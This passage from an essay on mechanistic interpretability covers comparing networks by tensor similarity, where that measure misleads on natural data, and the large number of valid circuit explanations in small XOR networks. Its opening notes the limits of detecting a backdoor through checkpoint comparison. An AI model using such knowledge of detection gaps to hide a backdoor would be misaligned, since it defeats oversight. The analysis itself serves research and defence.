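The outputs on marked images give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can compare them. Tensor similarity needs no images, but it does need a checkpoint from before the backdoor was added. Harmless further training also changes the function, so using the value of 0.24 to detect a backdoor would require knowing how large a difference such training usually produces.

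A fourth test compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model. Tensor similarity showed sharp transitions during training that were less distinct in the other measures. Because the model has two layers, some of these transitions could reflect a change in its internal steps rather than in the function it computes.

### Gaussian inputs and natural ones

Gaussian images are random noise, and real images occupy a tiny part of the space the noise covers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether this matters using the task of finding the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained networks on nine kinds of input and compared tensor similarity with output similarity on those inputs. The two measures had a correlation above 0.9 for eight of the nine kinds. The correlation was 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10, because many weights then had no influence on the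 answer.

Natural data may be closer to that exception than to the other eight, since pixels that never change and directions that never vary are common. Two examples show how far the comparisons can diverge:

- The functions x₁² and x₁² + 3x₂² have a tensor similarity of 0.58. If x₂ is always zero in the data, their outputs are identical.
- Take the sum of the squares of 100 inputs, and the same sum without x₁². Their tensor similarity is 0.9999. If only x₁ varies in the data and the other inputs are zero, the first function returns x₁² and the second always returns 0.

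The second case is more worrying because very high similarity occurs alongside complete failure on the data that matter. Exact matches don't have this problem, since two quadratic functions that agree on all Gaussian inputs agree everywhere. But approximate agreement on noise guarantees very little about photographs or text.

### How many explanations fit

P and Q are different networks that compute the same function. A single network can also have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

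*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* tested the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is deleted, then assigns a logical operation to each unit in it. The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

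The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that track its steps. XOR, for instance, could be computed as "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x". To test a match, one replaces the values of some units with their values on another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Setting the first hidden unit of P to 1 was one such replacement, since 1 is its value when all inputs are 1. The study tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly. Together they matched the network in 159 ways.

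The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but usually more than one remained.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the added noise. If a unit has a different value for each input, its values can be split into "low" and "high" in three places, and each split suggests a different logical operation. A circuit also passes the first test if it works alone, even if the deleted parts contributed to the answer in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to justify every part it leaves out. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language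 model imposes a similar condition, but that alone does not prove it is unique.

In a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Larger networks may be different, but Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid circuits to disappear at scale should show why.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. If two explanations both predict the outputs and the effects of the interventions they describe, either is adequate for those purposes. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

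The reply is less convincing when someone wants to remove a behaviour. If two separate circuits can each produce it, disabling only the circuit in the explanation may leave the behaviour intact. The existence of multiple explanations also matters when an organization relies on one as evidence about a system. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the premise that explanations are not unique and concludes that evidence from circuits does not hold up under defensible changes in the analysis.

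Accepting the reply also means giving up an aim that many researchers have for the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations meant to describe what really happens in a network from those that only offer useful rules of thumb, and reserves the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the first kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that recovering a network's true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

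Choosing the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example in which a symmetry of the model turns one minimal explanation into the other, so they are equally simple. One could count those two as the same explanation, just as the weight standard ignores how the hidden units are numbered. But the two algorithms for XOR would still count as different, because they differ in their steps and not only in which units carry them out.
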